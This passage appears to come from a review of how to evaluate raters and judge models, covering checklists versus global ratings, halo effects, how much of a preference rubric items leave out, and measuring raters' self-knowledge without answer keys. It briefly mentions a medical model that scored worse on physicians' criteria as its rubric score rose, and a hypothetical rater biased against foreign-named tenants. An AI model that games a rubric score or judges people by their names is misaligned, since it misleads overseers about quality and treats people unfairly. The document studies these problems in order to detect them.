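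The researchers also turned the checklist results and scores into rankings, then measured agreement between the two experts with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.43 for checklists, 0.35 for scores and 0.34 for explicit rankings. Without ties, a tau of 0.43 means the two experts order 71.5% of pairs the same way, and 0.34 means 67%. Six answers make 15 pairs, so the checklist's advantage is less than one pair per problem.

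Better agreement could mean only that the checklist covers fewer things. Arnal and colleagues also have something closer to an outside standard, because professionals wrote answers to 33 of the problems. Experts ranked these answers first 74% of the time, without knowing which ones the professionals had written. The professionals' answers met 94.9% of the checklist requirements, while the best model, Fable 5, met 61.9% across the full set of problems. The two were closer on the 1-to-5 scores, at 4.33 and 4.14.

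The checklist will exaggerate the gap between these answers and a model's, which may be why it looks like the more sensitive measure. The people who wrote the answers also wrote the problems and their checklists. They had to revise each problem or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model met no more than 60% of the requirements.

A project on clinical notes shows a similar difficulty. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians chose the best and worst of several AI-written notes for a case, then wrote a weighted rubric, which a judge model applied. The median gap between the best and worst notes was 82.9 percentage points, but this may be weaker evidence than it seems that items can capture an overall judgment.

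However, the researchers accepted a rubric only if, across three runs, the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, and the reported gap comes from 1,646 of those. Clinicians can evidently write items that reproduce a choice they have already made, but nearly half of the rubrics failed to do so. One clinician who struggled to separate two notes described it as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference."

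In a harder test, Shah and colleagues used two clinicians' rubrics for the same case to rank ten new notes. The median tau between the two rankings was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions of the AI system and 0.38 to 0.43 for the last three. They attribute the fall to better notes, which differed less from one another. The study didn't check these rankings against fresh overall judgments. Four of the nine researchers worked for Canvas Medical, which makes the system and paid for the rubrics.

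### Checklists and global ratings in clinical examinations

Medical educators have compared checklists with global rating scales for decades. *Measuring competence in central venous catheterization* defines a checklist as a record of whether each observable behaviour occurred. A global rating scale uses graded scores, either for the whole performance or for parts of it. Because a global scale can have several items, these comparisons often compare yes/no items with graded ones.

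*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) reports the most unfavourable result. In the study, 144 junior doctors each treated a simulated emergency patient. An examiner recorded whether the doctor had made 8 to 11 critical decisions correctly and on time, scored nine competencies from 1 to 7, and gave an overall mark from 1 to 10. The checklist of decisions correlated with the overall mark at only 0.19, compared with 0.85 for the nine competency scores.

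Eight examiners also scored videos of 22 of the doctors. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (1 means identical scores), was 0.30 for correct decisions and 0.39 for timely ones, compared with 0.50 for the overall mark and 0.49 for the clinical items on the graded scale. The examiners said afterwards that they had disagreed about whether the checklist items were relevant.

Dankbaar and colleagues go too far in concluding that global scales should replace checklists in general. For three of the four patients, doctors scored 92% to 96% on the checklist, which left little room to separate good performances from very good ones. Doctors who saw the fourth patient averaged 40%, although their overall marks were about as high as everyone else's. Much of the variation in checklist scores therefore came from which patient a doctor saw, and pooling the cases would have weakened the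 correlation between checklist scores and overall marks.

A study of heart scans had a better outside standard, the training level of the person doing the scan. Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013), in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, had 15 interns, 15 trainee cardiologists and 15 consultants scan the same healthy man. An expert who didn't know who had made each scan gave it an overall rating from 1 to 5 and later completed a detailed checklist. The overall rating and the checklist score correlated almost equally well with training level, at 0.76 and 0.74.

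Most of the checklist's apparent advantage in reliability seems to have come from its finer scale. When two experts scored ten scans, the intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.95 using the checklist and 0.61 using the overall rating. On the checklist, they graded each feature of each image from 0 to 5, for a maximum of 440 points. When Nielsen and colleagues converted the checklist scores to the same five-point scale as the overall rating, the correlation fell to 0.66.

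Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) found in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* that inexperienced raters did not need a checklist more than experienced raters did. Twelve raters scored videos of 12 students performing four tasks, such as suturing skin. They used yes/no checklists of 8 to 40 items and global scales with six to eight graded parts.

| Raters | Reliability of checklist | Reliability of global scale |
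|---|---|---|
| New to this kind of exam | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Experienced | 0.76 | 0.86 |

A student who fumbles a stitch and repeats it until it holds can get the same "yes" on a checklist as one who does it quickly and cleanly, while graded scales can record the difference. However, the raters always completed the checklist first, and doing so may have taught them what to look for and improved their global scores. Read and colleagues can't separate the two effects, and they suggest using checklists to train people for global rating.

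### Halo effects

A high correlation between item scores and an overall score can also be misleading, because a rater's overall impression may influence the verdict on each item. Psychologists call this a halo effect. For example, a rater who likes the tone of a letter to a landlord may read it less critically and miss a wrong deadline. The item scores will then match the overall score closely because both reflect the same impression.

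This explanation could account for several of the figures above. In the emergency study, the same examiner gave both the nine competency scores and the overall mark. In EuroExec, each expert's checklist ranking matched their own preference ranking with a tau of 0.67, far above the agreement between experts. But these figures could also arise because people have stable standards of their own, and because doctors who are good at one thing are often good at others.

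In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared AI-written survey articles separately on outline, content and references. Their verdicts on content matched those on outline 69.4% of the time, but those on references only 55.6%. The researchers suspect that headings and section titles influenced what experts thought of the content. That may be right, but a writer who understands a subject also tends to organise it well, which could explain the higher agreement too.

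Measurements of halo in judge models are ambiguous in the same way. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly scores for different essay traits still correlated after a statistical adjustment. The correlation averaged 0.264 for judge models, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers fitted the statistical model to people alone, but the same people ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 when it included the judges. The paper warns against comparing halo figures from different analyses.

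A common precaution is to show a judge model one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did in its main runs. But the judge still reads the whole answer, so good writing can influence its verdict on the deadline. Because the items are checkable, an auditor can test for this directly by putting the same wrong deadline into a polished letter and a clumsy one. The test is whether the rater accepts it more often in the polished letter. To test whether items track overall quality, it is also safer to have different people give the item scores and the overall verdicts.

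### When itemising helps and when it costs validity

Itemising works best when people know in advance what a good performance contains. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* describes a 22-item list for scrubbing, gowning and gloving, a procedure with fixed steps. Observers agreed almost perfectly (intraclass correlation 0.99), and the scores distinguished people with different amounts of surgical experience. Exam questions with official answers also have known content to check. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judge models gave higher scores and agreed less with each other when they graded without the rubric, and the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect.

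Itemising makes scores less valid when the items record only whether each part is present, but quality depends on how well each part is done or how the parts fit together. Experts can lose points for skipping steps they don't need. Chen and colleagues add that a list of criteria in effect lets a judge ignore everything else, and that criteria in longer lists can interfere with one another in more ways. Grading items on a scale can recover some of the lost detail, but *SoK* reports that finer scales lower agreement in legal grading, so the added detail may bring more noise.

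The choice also depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer choosing between two systems that advise tenants can quickly compare whole answers of similar length, and this may capture qualities that nobody listed. But the developer needs the deadline item to find out which system misstates deadlines, even if its score is a weak indicator of which answer is better overall.

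## Estimating how much of a preference the items leave out

Suppose two replies to the tenant get the same verdict on every rubric item, yet four out of five tenants prefer the same reply. Something outside the items explains the preference. It may be a criterion nobody thought of, which the rubric's writer can add, or something no list would capture.

### Sources of the residual

The residual, meaning what the checkable items leave unsettled, has at least six sources. The choice of weights can also leave a verdict open, but that happens even when the list of items is complete.

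| Source | Example | Could a longer rubric remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria nobody wrote | The reply should tell the tenant to keep proof of posting | Yes, once somebody thinks of it |
| Criteria people can state but not check | The letter should be firm without provoking the landlord | The writer can list it, but it still won't have an answer key |
| Items in combination | A draft letter helps if the deadline is right and hurts if it is wrong | Only for combinations the writer foresees |
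| Unstated shared taste | Most readers find the letter stiff and can't explain why | No, unless somebody finds the words |
| Differences between people | One tenant welcomes a confrontation and another dreads it | No, though each could have a separate rubric |
| Noise | A tired rater clicks on the wrong reply | No, but averaging more ratings reduces it |

These sources are hard to tell apart in practice. With only one rating from each person, a lasting difference in taste looks the same as a careless click. Unstated taste also becomes an ordinary missing criterion once somebody describes it, so how much remains unstated depends on how hard people have tried to describe it.

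### Why a list falls short

Test designers call it construct underrepresentation when a test covers only part of what it is supposed to measure. A driving test that left out reversing would have this fault even if the examiners marked it perfectly. In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) take this idea from the psychologist Samuel Messick and apply it to rubrics for creative writing. Rubric writers set their criteria in advance, but a story can succeed in a way that nobody anticipated. Zou and Xu conclude that no finite rubric can, even in principle, cover everything that makes a piece of creative writing good.

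That seems too strong as a general rule. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, makes a similar case about university marking but exempts some technical tasks, where quality may consist only of correctness, efficiency and robustness. The argument is about work such as essays and designs, which can be good in very different ways.

Published lists for marking essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria. Sadler compiled more than 50 from such lists and could have added more. Any list short enough to use is therefore a sample from a larger pool, and some essays will have important features it omits. A marker who notices such a feature while marking faces a dilemma over whether to count it, because the university has in effect promised students that only the published criteria count. Sadler adds that some criteria may be impossible to put into words,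 so people can learn to recognise them only through shared experience.

Sadler doesn't think that more criteria would solve this, because criteria overlap and affect one another. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and the number of larger combinations is

$$2^6 - 1 - 6 - 15 = 42$$

Any of these could matter to a particular essay, and the more parts a marker splits the judgment into, the harder they are to recombine. Zou and Xu make the same complaint about weighted sums. A character's psychology affects whether the plot makes sense, so separate points for psychology and plot can't show how well the two fit. But a rubric can include an item about that fit, so the objection applies mainly to lists of isolated qualities.

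Sadler also proposes a two-part test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. The list fails if someone can find or create outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but isn't of high quality. An auditor could test the tenant's rubric by looking for a reply that passes all five items but that no housing adviser would send. One clear example would show that the list is incomplete. But somebody has to decide which replies are outstanding, and Sadler accepts that there is no independent way to verify such judgments. The article's evidence comes mostly from conversations with academics and earlier research on judgment, so it doesn't show how much a typical list leaves out.

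### Three models of the same preference

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a Stanford-led team (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much of a preference the items leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million recorded judgments from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. They set 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a project would accept a code change, whether a conference would accept a paper, and whether a story would get many upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for stories written from shared prompts.

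They then compared three ways of predicting each outcome:

1. **Programs alone.** Code measures features of the text, such as whether a code change makes failing tests pass.
2. **Programs plus stated criteria.** A judge model also scores the text on criteria in words. One for stories is that the prose should have no stumbles when read aloud.
3. **The full model.** A language model, Llama-3.1-8B, learns from the texts and their outcomes directly. One version also sees the criteria scores, and the researchers use whichever version does better.

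The researchers measure performance by AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that wasn't preferred. Guessing gives 0.5. They call the increase in AUC from programs to stated criteria the verifiability gap, and the further increase from stated criteria to the full model the articulability gap.

Programs are only a rough stand-in for checkable items. One program estimates the shape of a story's plot from its paragraphing and use of verbs, but those features aren't enough to verify it. A person with the right document could also check some criteria that no program can.

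An automated search found the criteria, partly by showing a language model texts that the current list had misjudged and asking it for new criteria. For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and AUC was levelling off at about 0.668. The full model reached 0.792, so the added criteria closed a little under a third of the gap between the 8-item list and the full model.

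The researchers also tried methods that let criteria interact, including decision trees and explicit pairs of criteria, but these predicted no better. Sadler's combinations therefore don't seem to explain this gap, at least not combinations of the criteria already found.

### Allowing for criteria nobody found

Spangher and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate what a longer search would add. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many animals or species they haven't seen. If most of the animals in a new catch belong to species already on the list, there are probably few species left to find. Here each criterion counts as a species, and each round of the search counts as a catch.

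Let $\mu$ be the share of proposals in the last round that were new, and $G$ the improvement in AUC that the search had achieved. The criteria already found then represent about $1-\mu$ of what the search would propose. If it tends to find valuable criteria first, the undiscovered ones can't be worth more per proposal, so they can add at most

$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For story upvotes, $G$ was 0.015 and $\mu$ was 0.367, which gives

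$$0.015 \times \frac{0.367}{0.633} \approx 0.009$$

and raises the most that the criteria could achieve from 0.665 to 0.674.

The researchers tested the bound by truncating seven completed searches at a total of 30 points and checking whether the later gains stayed within it. According to the main text, they did at all 30 points, but in the detailed results in the appendix they did at only 18, with two more borderline cases. Most failures came early in a search, and from the third round onwards the bound held in 13 of 16 cases.

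A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only what the same search would have found. When the researchers added criteria from three other published search methods, AUC for story upvotes rose to 0.703. That gain of 0.038 is more than four times the bound. The gain from the other methods exceeded the bound on 10 of the 13 tasks that had one. The researchers responded by calculating a second ceiling that includes the extra criteria. For stories, this ceiling is 0.712.

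No expert wrote a rubric for the study, which could matter a good deal because judges in RubricBench did much better with experts' rubrics.

### The articulated share

The articulated share compares how far the criteria and the full model each improve on guessing:

$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC of criteria} - 0.5}{\text{AUC of full model} - 0.5}$$

For story upvotes, this is

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%$$

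The 57% is a share of only the part of the preference that the full model can predict, so it doesn't mean that readers could explain 57% of their reasons. The full model is far from perfect, at 0.792, and the calculation mostly leaves out noise and purely personal taste.

The full model may also have learned features that have nothing to do with quality. The researchers listed 70 suspect features for stories, such as the number of dialogue punctuation marks, and statistically removed their influence from the full model's scores. AUC fell to 0.737, or about 0.73 in the main text's rounder estimate of where the decline levels off. The articulated share then rises to 70% or 72%. Using the higher ceiling for the criteria as well makes a bigger difference:

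| AUC of criteria | AUC of full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.665 (original search) | 0.792 (uncorrected) | 57% |
| 0.665 | 0.737 (suspect features removed) | 70% |
| 0.712 (other methods and bound added) | 0.792 | 73% |
| 0.712 | 0.737 | 89% |

The gap never closes completely, but 57% is clearly at the low end. The two figures that use 0.737 are probably too high, because the correction applies only to the full model, while the criteria's result still includes any benefit from the same features. Some of the suspect features may also be matters of taste. One of the most predictive was "fragmented staccato paragraphing", which readers might well like or dislike for its own sake.

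### What the story gap contains

Timing explains some of the remaining gap. A story posted early in a thread has longer to collect votes. Time of posting and position in the thread predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did from the text. When the researchers added them to the list of suspect features, the full model's advantage fell from 0.097 to 0.037. That may overcorrect, since committed writers may both post early and write well. Among stories posted at similar points in the thread, the advantage was between 0.057 and 0.089.

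Much of what the criteria miss can be put into words. In another test, a judge model described each story in 60 words without seeing its votes, and the researchers trained a model on the descriptions alone. It scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained the same way on the stories themselves and 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions thus kept 77% of the story-trained model's advantage over the criteria. In a smaller version of the test, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference (0.741 against 0.746).

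Readers' preferences therefore seem to depend largely on things that someone can point out in a particular story, such as a comic twist, but the researchers couldn't produce a list of general criteria that picks out the right things in every story. So "inarticulable" is a misleading word for most of the gap, which fits Sadler's point about preset criteria better than the idea that taste is beyond words.

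A simpler test on academic papers gave a similar result. When the judge model answered a single yes-or-no question about whether a paper would be highly cited, its AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.724 for the criteria. However, the model may have learned in training which papers became famous, and its yes-or-no answers don't include reasons.

### Shares by field

All three models are available for 28 of the 42 tasks. The table shows one task from each field, with shares calculated from the published AUCs.

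| Task | Programs | Plus criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounties for coding answers | 0.739 | 0.787 | 0.811 | 92% |
| Public comments that got a response from a US agency | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Most-read BBC articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Votes on mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
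| Citations of academic papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

The researchers grouped 19 of the tasks by field and averaged the share that the criteria missed in each. The average was 39% for peer review and creative writing, 15% for humour, 14% for code and for public comments on regulations, 12% for mathematics and 11% for press releases. The creative-writing average comes from only two tasks, and tasks within one field can differ widely. In code, for example, the criteria missed 28% for changes that a project might accept and 8% for coding bounties.

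Stated criteria such as misdirection captured most of what the full model could predict about jokes, though programs captured much less. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Humour may therefore suit a rubric that a judge applies, even though most of its items would have no answer key.

A share can be high because the full model predicts poorly, rather than because people have explained their taste well. The criteria matched the full model completely on one editors' list of the year's best very short stories, but neither model predicted the editors' picks much better than chance (0.605 and 0.593).

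### Larger crowds

The gap between the criteria and the full model was larger on tasks where more people contributed to the outcome (rank correlation 0.46 over 28 tasks). Within academia, the articulated share was 64% for selection for a conference talk or spotlight, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group shares and revises too often for anyone to write down.

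The evidence for that is weak. The number of people choosing varies with the kind of outcome, since editors usually choose in small groups and upvotes come from crowds. Crowds also respond to things besides quality, such as how early a story appears, and an editor who has to defend a choice may prefer reasons that are easy to state. The researchers call the association modest, as it explains only about 15% of the variation between tasks.

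Some of what looks like unstated taste in a large group is disagreement about how to weigh criteria that people can state. In one task, the models predicted which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit communities for long-form writing. A single set of criteria and weights for all four reached an AUC of 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. With the same criteria but separate weights for each community, AUC ranged from 0.696 to 0.837. The four communities' moderators had different priorities, and pooling their decisions had made those priorities look impossible to state. However, fitting separate weights for subfields didn't close the gap in any of eight other tasks.

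### Choosing by the stated criteria

A developer who rewards a model for meeting stated criteria may lose whatever else people liked. Spangher and colleagues first looked at real choices between competing texts, such as several answers to one question. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model predicted people's choices more often than the criteria-based model did. When only one of the two models was correct, it was the full model about three times in five for stories and more than four times in five for citations.

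They then had three language models write 18 responses to each prompt, under instructions that ranged from casual to literary, and added real human responses. No people judged these pools, so the researchers compared the full model's rankings with those based on the criteria. On average, the full model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked response was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's.

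For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice highest. It was half dialogue and got full marks for escalation and payoff. The full model ranked a first-person account with no dialogue highest. Each piece came around tenth out of 22 in the other ranking.

The researchers conclude that selecting for stated criteria moves writing away from unstated preference more than the reverse. This is plausible, but the two percentiles aren't far apart, and part of the asymmetry is expected. The full model captures most of what the criteria measure, so the texts it scores highest will tend to do well on them, but the criteria miss whatever only the full model captures. Picking the best of about 20 texts is also much weaker pressure than training, which the researchers left for later work. The medical model that did worse on physicians' criteria as its rubric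 score rose is more direct evidence of the danger.

### How far to trust the estimates

The researchers took all the outcomes from existing votes, acceptances and prizes, and did not ask readers which of two stories was better. This makes the data realistic and very large, but each outcome also reflects things other than quality. A project may reject good code because it has other priorities, and citations measure attention as well as merit.

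Whatever the full model learns from these other influences counts as unstated preference unless somebody removes it. The researchers corrected the full model for suspect features on 13 tasks, and it still beat the criteria on only three: story upvotes, citations, and whether an agency agreed with a public comment. On the last, the margin was 0.568 to 0.563, effectively a tie. The researchers consider the correction too strict to count against the other ten, because it also removes real quality that accompanies a suspect feature, as when longer stories may be better stories. That is a fair defence of the method, but the gap clearly survives the correction on only two tasks.

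The estimates could also be wrong in the other direction, because people can share preferences that the full model doesn't capture. For a major machine-learning conference, the average recommendation of half a paper's reviewers predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model. Part of that gap exists because the recommendations feed into the decision, but reviewers probably also notice things in a paper that an 8-billion-parameter model misses. A better model would raise the denominator and lower the articulated share.

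For most tasks, the data can't separate shared taste from differences between individuals. A story could get 200 upvotes because everyone liked it a little, or because one group loved it and another was bored. The researchers have individual ratings only for peer review, and they say they haven't shown that the gap is tacit knowledge.

Predicting a preference also doesn't show that the preference is correct. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred responses with broken links. A full model trained on their choices would learn to favour such responses, while a list of sensible criteria wouldn't. The formula would count the workers' mistake as unstated preference, lowering the articulated share just as good taste that the criteria left out would.

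## Judging raters' self-knowledge where no answer key exists

Suppose an audit finds that a rater's confidence predicts its mistakes about deadlines, word counts and draft letters well. The same rater reports 90% confidence that a reply is firm without provoking the landlord (item 5). No answer key can show whether that figure is as reliable. The auditor can assume that the rater judges its own accuracy as well here as on the checkable items, or can look for something other than correctness that its confidence should predict.

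### Whether self-knowledge carries over between tasks

Psychologists usually give the same people several tasks and check whether those with good self-knowledge on one also have it on the others. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Audrey Mazancieux and colleagues gave 181 young adults four tasks of 40 trials each. People recalled which words had appeared together, answered general knowledge questions, decided which of two circles held more dots, and added up the digits in a string such as 7A5N2 while remembering its letters. Each question had two possible answers, and people rated their confidence after every choice.

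M-ratios correlated positively for all six pairs of tasks, and the 95% interval excluded zero for five of the pairs. The correlations ranged from 0.28 (dots and word pairs) to 0.69 (dots and general knowledge). Shared skill probably doesn't explain the correlations, because some appeared between tasks on which people's skill was unrelated.

The result depends on the method, though. The researchers planned to use AUROC2, but switched to a hierarchical estimate of M-ratio after collecting the data. When they calculated each person's M-ratio separately, only two of the six correlations were clear, at 0.21 and 0.25. Their simulations support the switch, since the hierarchical method came closer to the true correlations when each person had only 40 trials.

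To see what such correlations are worth to an auditor, take two raters at random. If scores on both tasks follow bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$, the rater with the higher score on the first task also has the higher score on the second with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This probability is 59% for a correlation of 0.28 and 74% for 0.69. For the two correlations between separately calculated M-ratios, it is 57% and 58%, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Even a high correlation would only help to rank raters. People's M-ratios were much higher on the two memory tasks than on the dots task, so a good score on one task doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

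Most earlier studies found no clear correlation between people's self-knowledge on different kinds of task, but they were small, with 23 to 52 participants. A study of 30 people would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only a little over a third of the time. *Human Metacognition Across Domains* (Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues, 2018) pooled the earlier experiments and found a link between tasks involving different senses, but unclear evidence for one between vision and memory.

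The form of the question also seems to matter. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, ran three online experiments with 100 people each, using clusters of circles for both a visual task and a memory task. M-ratios correlated when both tasks asked people to choose between two clusters. They found no significant correlation when either the memory task or both tasks asked a yes-or-no question about a single cluster. A rubric item also asks a yes-or-no question about a single answer. A sample of 100 could have missed a weak correlation, but these experiments give an auditor little reason to expect a strong one.

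An auditor can't assume that raters who judge their own accuracy well on one rubric item will do so on another that looks similar. *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study, tested self-knowledge in vision, memory and two knowledge quizzes, one on nutrition and one on the world economy. Self-knowledge on different tasks shared up to 15% to 20% of its variation, a correlation of about 0.4. The correlation was lowest between the two quizzes, although the researchers had matched them for difficulty and appearance. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* (Mazancieux, Hat and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten tasks from three studies and found only weak signs of a general ability, with perceptual tasks forming one cluster and cognitive tasks another.

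All of these tasks had right answers, as M-ratio requires. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, warn that such measures cannot assess judgments with no observable test of correctness, such as those about one's own feelings. Inferring a rater's self-knowledge about tone from its self-knowledge about deadlines is therefore an extrapolation, and there is some reason to expect it to fail. A rater may doubt its verdict on a deadline because it couldn't find the clause, but doubt its verdict on tone because it can think of two reasonable standards. Being good at noticing the first kind of doubt may not help it notice the second.

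The evidence on transfer also comes from people, so it shows very little about judge models. A judge model's M-ratio can differ between two tasks even when both tasks have right answers.

### Confidence in choices between goods

Researchers who study buying and eating have long worked without an answer key, because a preference for one snack over another can't be marked wrong. In *Confidence in value-based choice*, De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2012) asked people to choose between foods, rate their confidence in each choice, and bid for each food separately. People were more confident when the two bids were further apart, and when they were confident, they more often chose the food with the higher bid.

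Another test is to repeat the choice. Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017) found in *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions* that people were more likely to change their minds about a repeated choice if they had been unsure the first time. Confident choices also formed fewer cycles, in which someone prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A.

An auditor can adapt AUROC2 to this kind of test by counting a repeated verdict as "correct". Suppose a rater judges the tone of 100 letters, then judges them again a month later in a different order. It had high confidence in 60 of its first verdicts and repeats 57 of them. It had low confidence in the other 40 and repeats 26. High confidence therefore accompanied 57 of the 83 repeated verdicts (69%) and 3 of the 17 changed ones (18%), so

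$$\text{AUROC2} = 0.5 + \frac{0.69 - 0.18}{2} \approx 0.76$$

This rater is good at predicting which of its verdicts will last. Whether the lasting ones are any good is another matter.

The changed verdicts give a minimum error rate if each letter has a right answer that stayed the same. One verdict in each changed pair must then be wrong, so at least 17 of the 200 verdicts (8.5%) are mistakes. The changes don't give a similar maximum, because a rater can make the same mistake both times.

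### Measuring self-knowledge about preferences

In *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, Plate, Govil and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of repetition to build a measure of self-knowledge that needs no right answers. They recruited 128 people online for three tasks. In one, people chose between a small payment soon and a larger one later, and in another, between a small certain payment and a lottery whose odds were sometimes partly hidden. After each choice, they rated from 1 to 4 how confident they were that it reflected their true preference. One randomly chosen trial determined a real bonus, so people had a reason to choose what they wanted.

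The third task had right answers. People judged which way a striped pattern tilted and reported high or low confidence with the same button press. They did one version with constant contrast and another with varying contrast.

For the money tasks, the researchers first used each person's choices to estimate what every option was worth to that person. Their model of confidence then has two stages. In the first, the person compares the two options, with some random noise in the comparison, and picks one. In the second, the person divides the perceived difference by an estimate of the noise:

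$$\text{confidence signal} = \frac{|\text{perceived difference in value}|}{\text{estimated noise}}$$

Suppose the larger, later payment is worth £2 more to someone on average, but the difference they perceive varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of £2. They will choose to wait about 84% of the time. If they know how variable their judgment is, they should expect to wait about that often. If they think the standard deviation is £1, they will expect to wait 98% of the time, and if they think it is £4, only 69%.

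Plate and colleagues call the variability of this estimate meta-uncertainty. Someone with high meta-uncertainty may feel almost sure of one choice and doubtful about another that is just as close, so their confidence poorly predicts which choices they would repeat.

Meta-uncertainty correlated at 0.58 between the two money tasks (95% interval 0.29 to 0.80). How sharply people distinguished between the options explained almost none of this correlation. The correlation was 0.84 between the two versions of the tilt task, which isn't surprising because they are so similar. The four correlations between a money task and a version of the tilt task were all positive, but only one had substantial statistical support. The researchers also tried to fit M-ratio to the same data, but the estimates never stabilized.

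The 0.58 correlation is good evidence that people differ in how well they know their own preferences, and that researchers can measure this with fewer than 100 choices per task. However, both money tasks used the same four-point scale, so some of the correlation may come from how people habitually use that scale. The tilt task collected confidence differently, which may have weakened its link to the money tasks. The auditor wants to go from items with right answers to value items, the step with the least support here.

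The measure also depends on the researchers' model of what people want. If someone takes a smaller, earlier payment because rent is due on Friday, a model that includes only amounts and delays may treat that sensible choice as noise. These people were also choosing for themselves, whereas a rater who judges a letter to a landlord is judging what would suit the tenant, and may do so very consistently without understanding the tenant at all.

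### A consistent, confident and prejudiced rater

Without an answer key, an auditor could test whether a rater gives the same verdict when asked again, whether the verdict agrees with the rater's own valuations, whether the rater keeps it after reflection and new arguments, or whether informed people agree with it. On each test, a rater with good self-knowledge should be more confident in the verdicts that pass.

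| Test | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the verdict later | Stability | Memory or a fixed prejudice also produces repetition |
| Compare it with the rater's separate valuations | Coherence | The same bias can affect both |
| Offer time and arguments | Resistance to objections | A stubborn rater passes and an open-minded one may fail |
| Ask informed people | Shared judgment | The panel may share a bias, and a perceptive minority fails |

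A rater might find the same words more aggressive when the tenant has a foreign name. It might mark these letters as provoking with 95% confidence and give the same verdicts a month later. Because no verdicts change, the auditor can't calculate AUROC2 for repetition. If the rater scores each letter's tone separately from 1 to 10, these letters get low scores too. Given time to reflect, it can probably find a sentence in the letter that seems to justify its verdict, and colleagues with the same prejudice will agree.

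Such confidence could come from how little the rater's remembered examples vary. *Confidence in Evaluations and Value-Based Decisions Reflects Variation in Experienced Values* presents experiments in which people's confidence in evaluating something depended on how much their earlier experiences with it had varied. A rater that remembers only three letters from foreign tenants may still feel sure because all three were heated.

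Separate valuations can also be wrong without any prejudice. *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know* (Frömer, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) used people's earlier ratings of consumer goods as estimates of the goods' true value. In its experiments, showing an item for longer made people more likely to choose it when the options were good and less likely when they were poor. A choice can therefore differ from a rating because of how long the item was shown, and an auditor who sees the two conflict doesn't know which is wrong.

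Reflection at least allows reasons to affect the rater's judgment, but the result depends on which reasons the rater encounters. Research can even strengthen a mistaken judgment, as it did in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment. An auditor should therefore present arguments on both sides, in random order, and record whether the rater can identify which one changed its judgment.

The prejudiced rater would fail a different test, in which the auditor shows it the same letters under different names. Say it accepts the tone of 80 letters out of 100 under one name, but only 50 of the same 100 under another. At least 30 letters then received different verdicts because of the name. The auditor can see this fault without knowing the right tone, as long as they hold that the name shouldn't matter. That is also a value judgment, but people who disagree about tone can share it. However, the auditor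 has to suspect the prejudice before they can test for it.

The same approach suits judge models. Simply repeating the question is a weak test because a model at the lowest temperature will usually repeat its verdict, so the auditor should change something irrelevant, such as the name or the order in which two replies appear.

### Testing verdicts on proportion and tone

To test verdicts on proportion (item 4), the auditor can ask the rater for the smallest sum that would justify each step, such as a reminder, a formal complaint or a threat of court action, before showing it any replies. Suppose the rater sets £300 as the minimum for a threat of court action, then accepts one over £250 with 90% confidence. That verdict conflicts with the rater's own standard. With enough such conflicts, the auditor can test whether the rater was less confident in them than in its other verdicts.

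These thresholds serve as an answer key for whether the rater applies its own standard, but they can't show whether £300 is a sensible figure. The rater may also have a good reason for departing from them, perhaps that this landlord has already ignored three letters. In that case the threshold was too simple, and it would be unfair to mark the verdict as a mistake.

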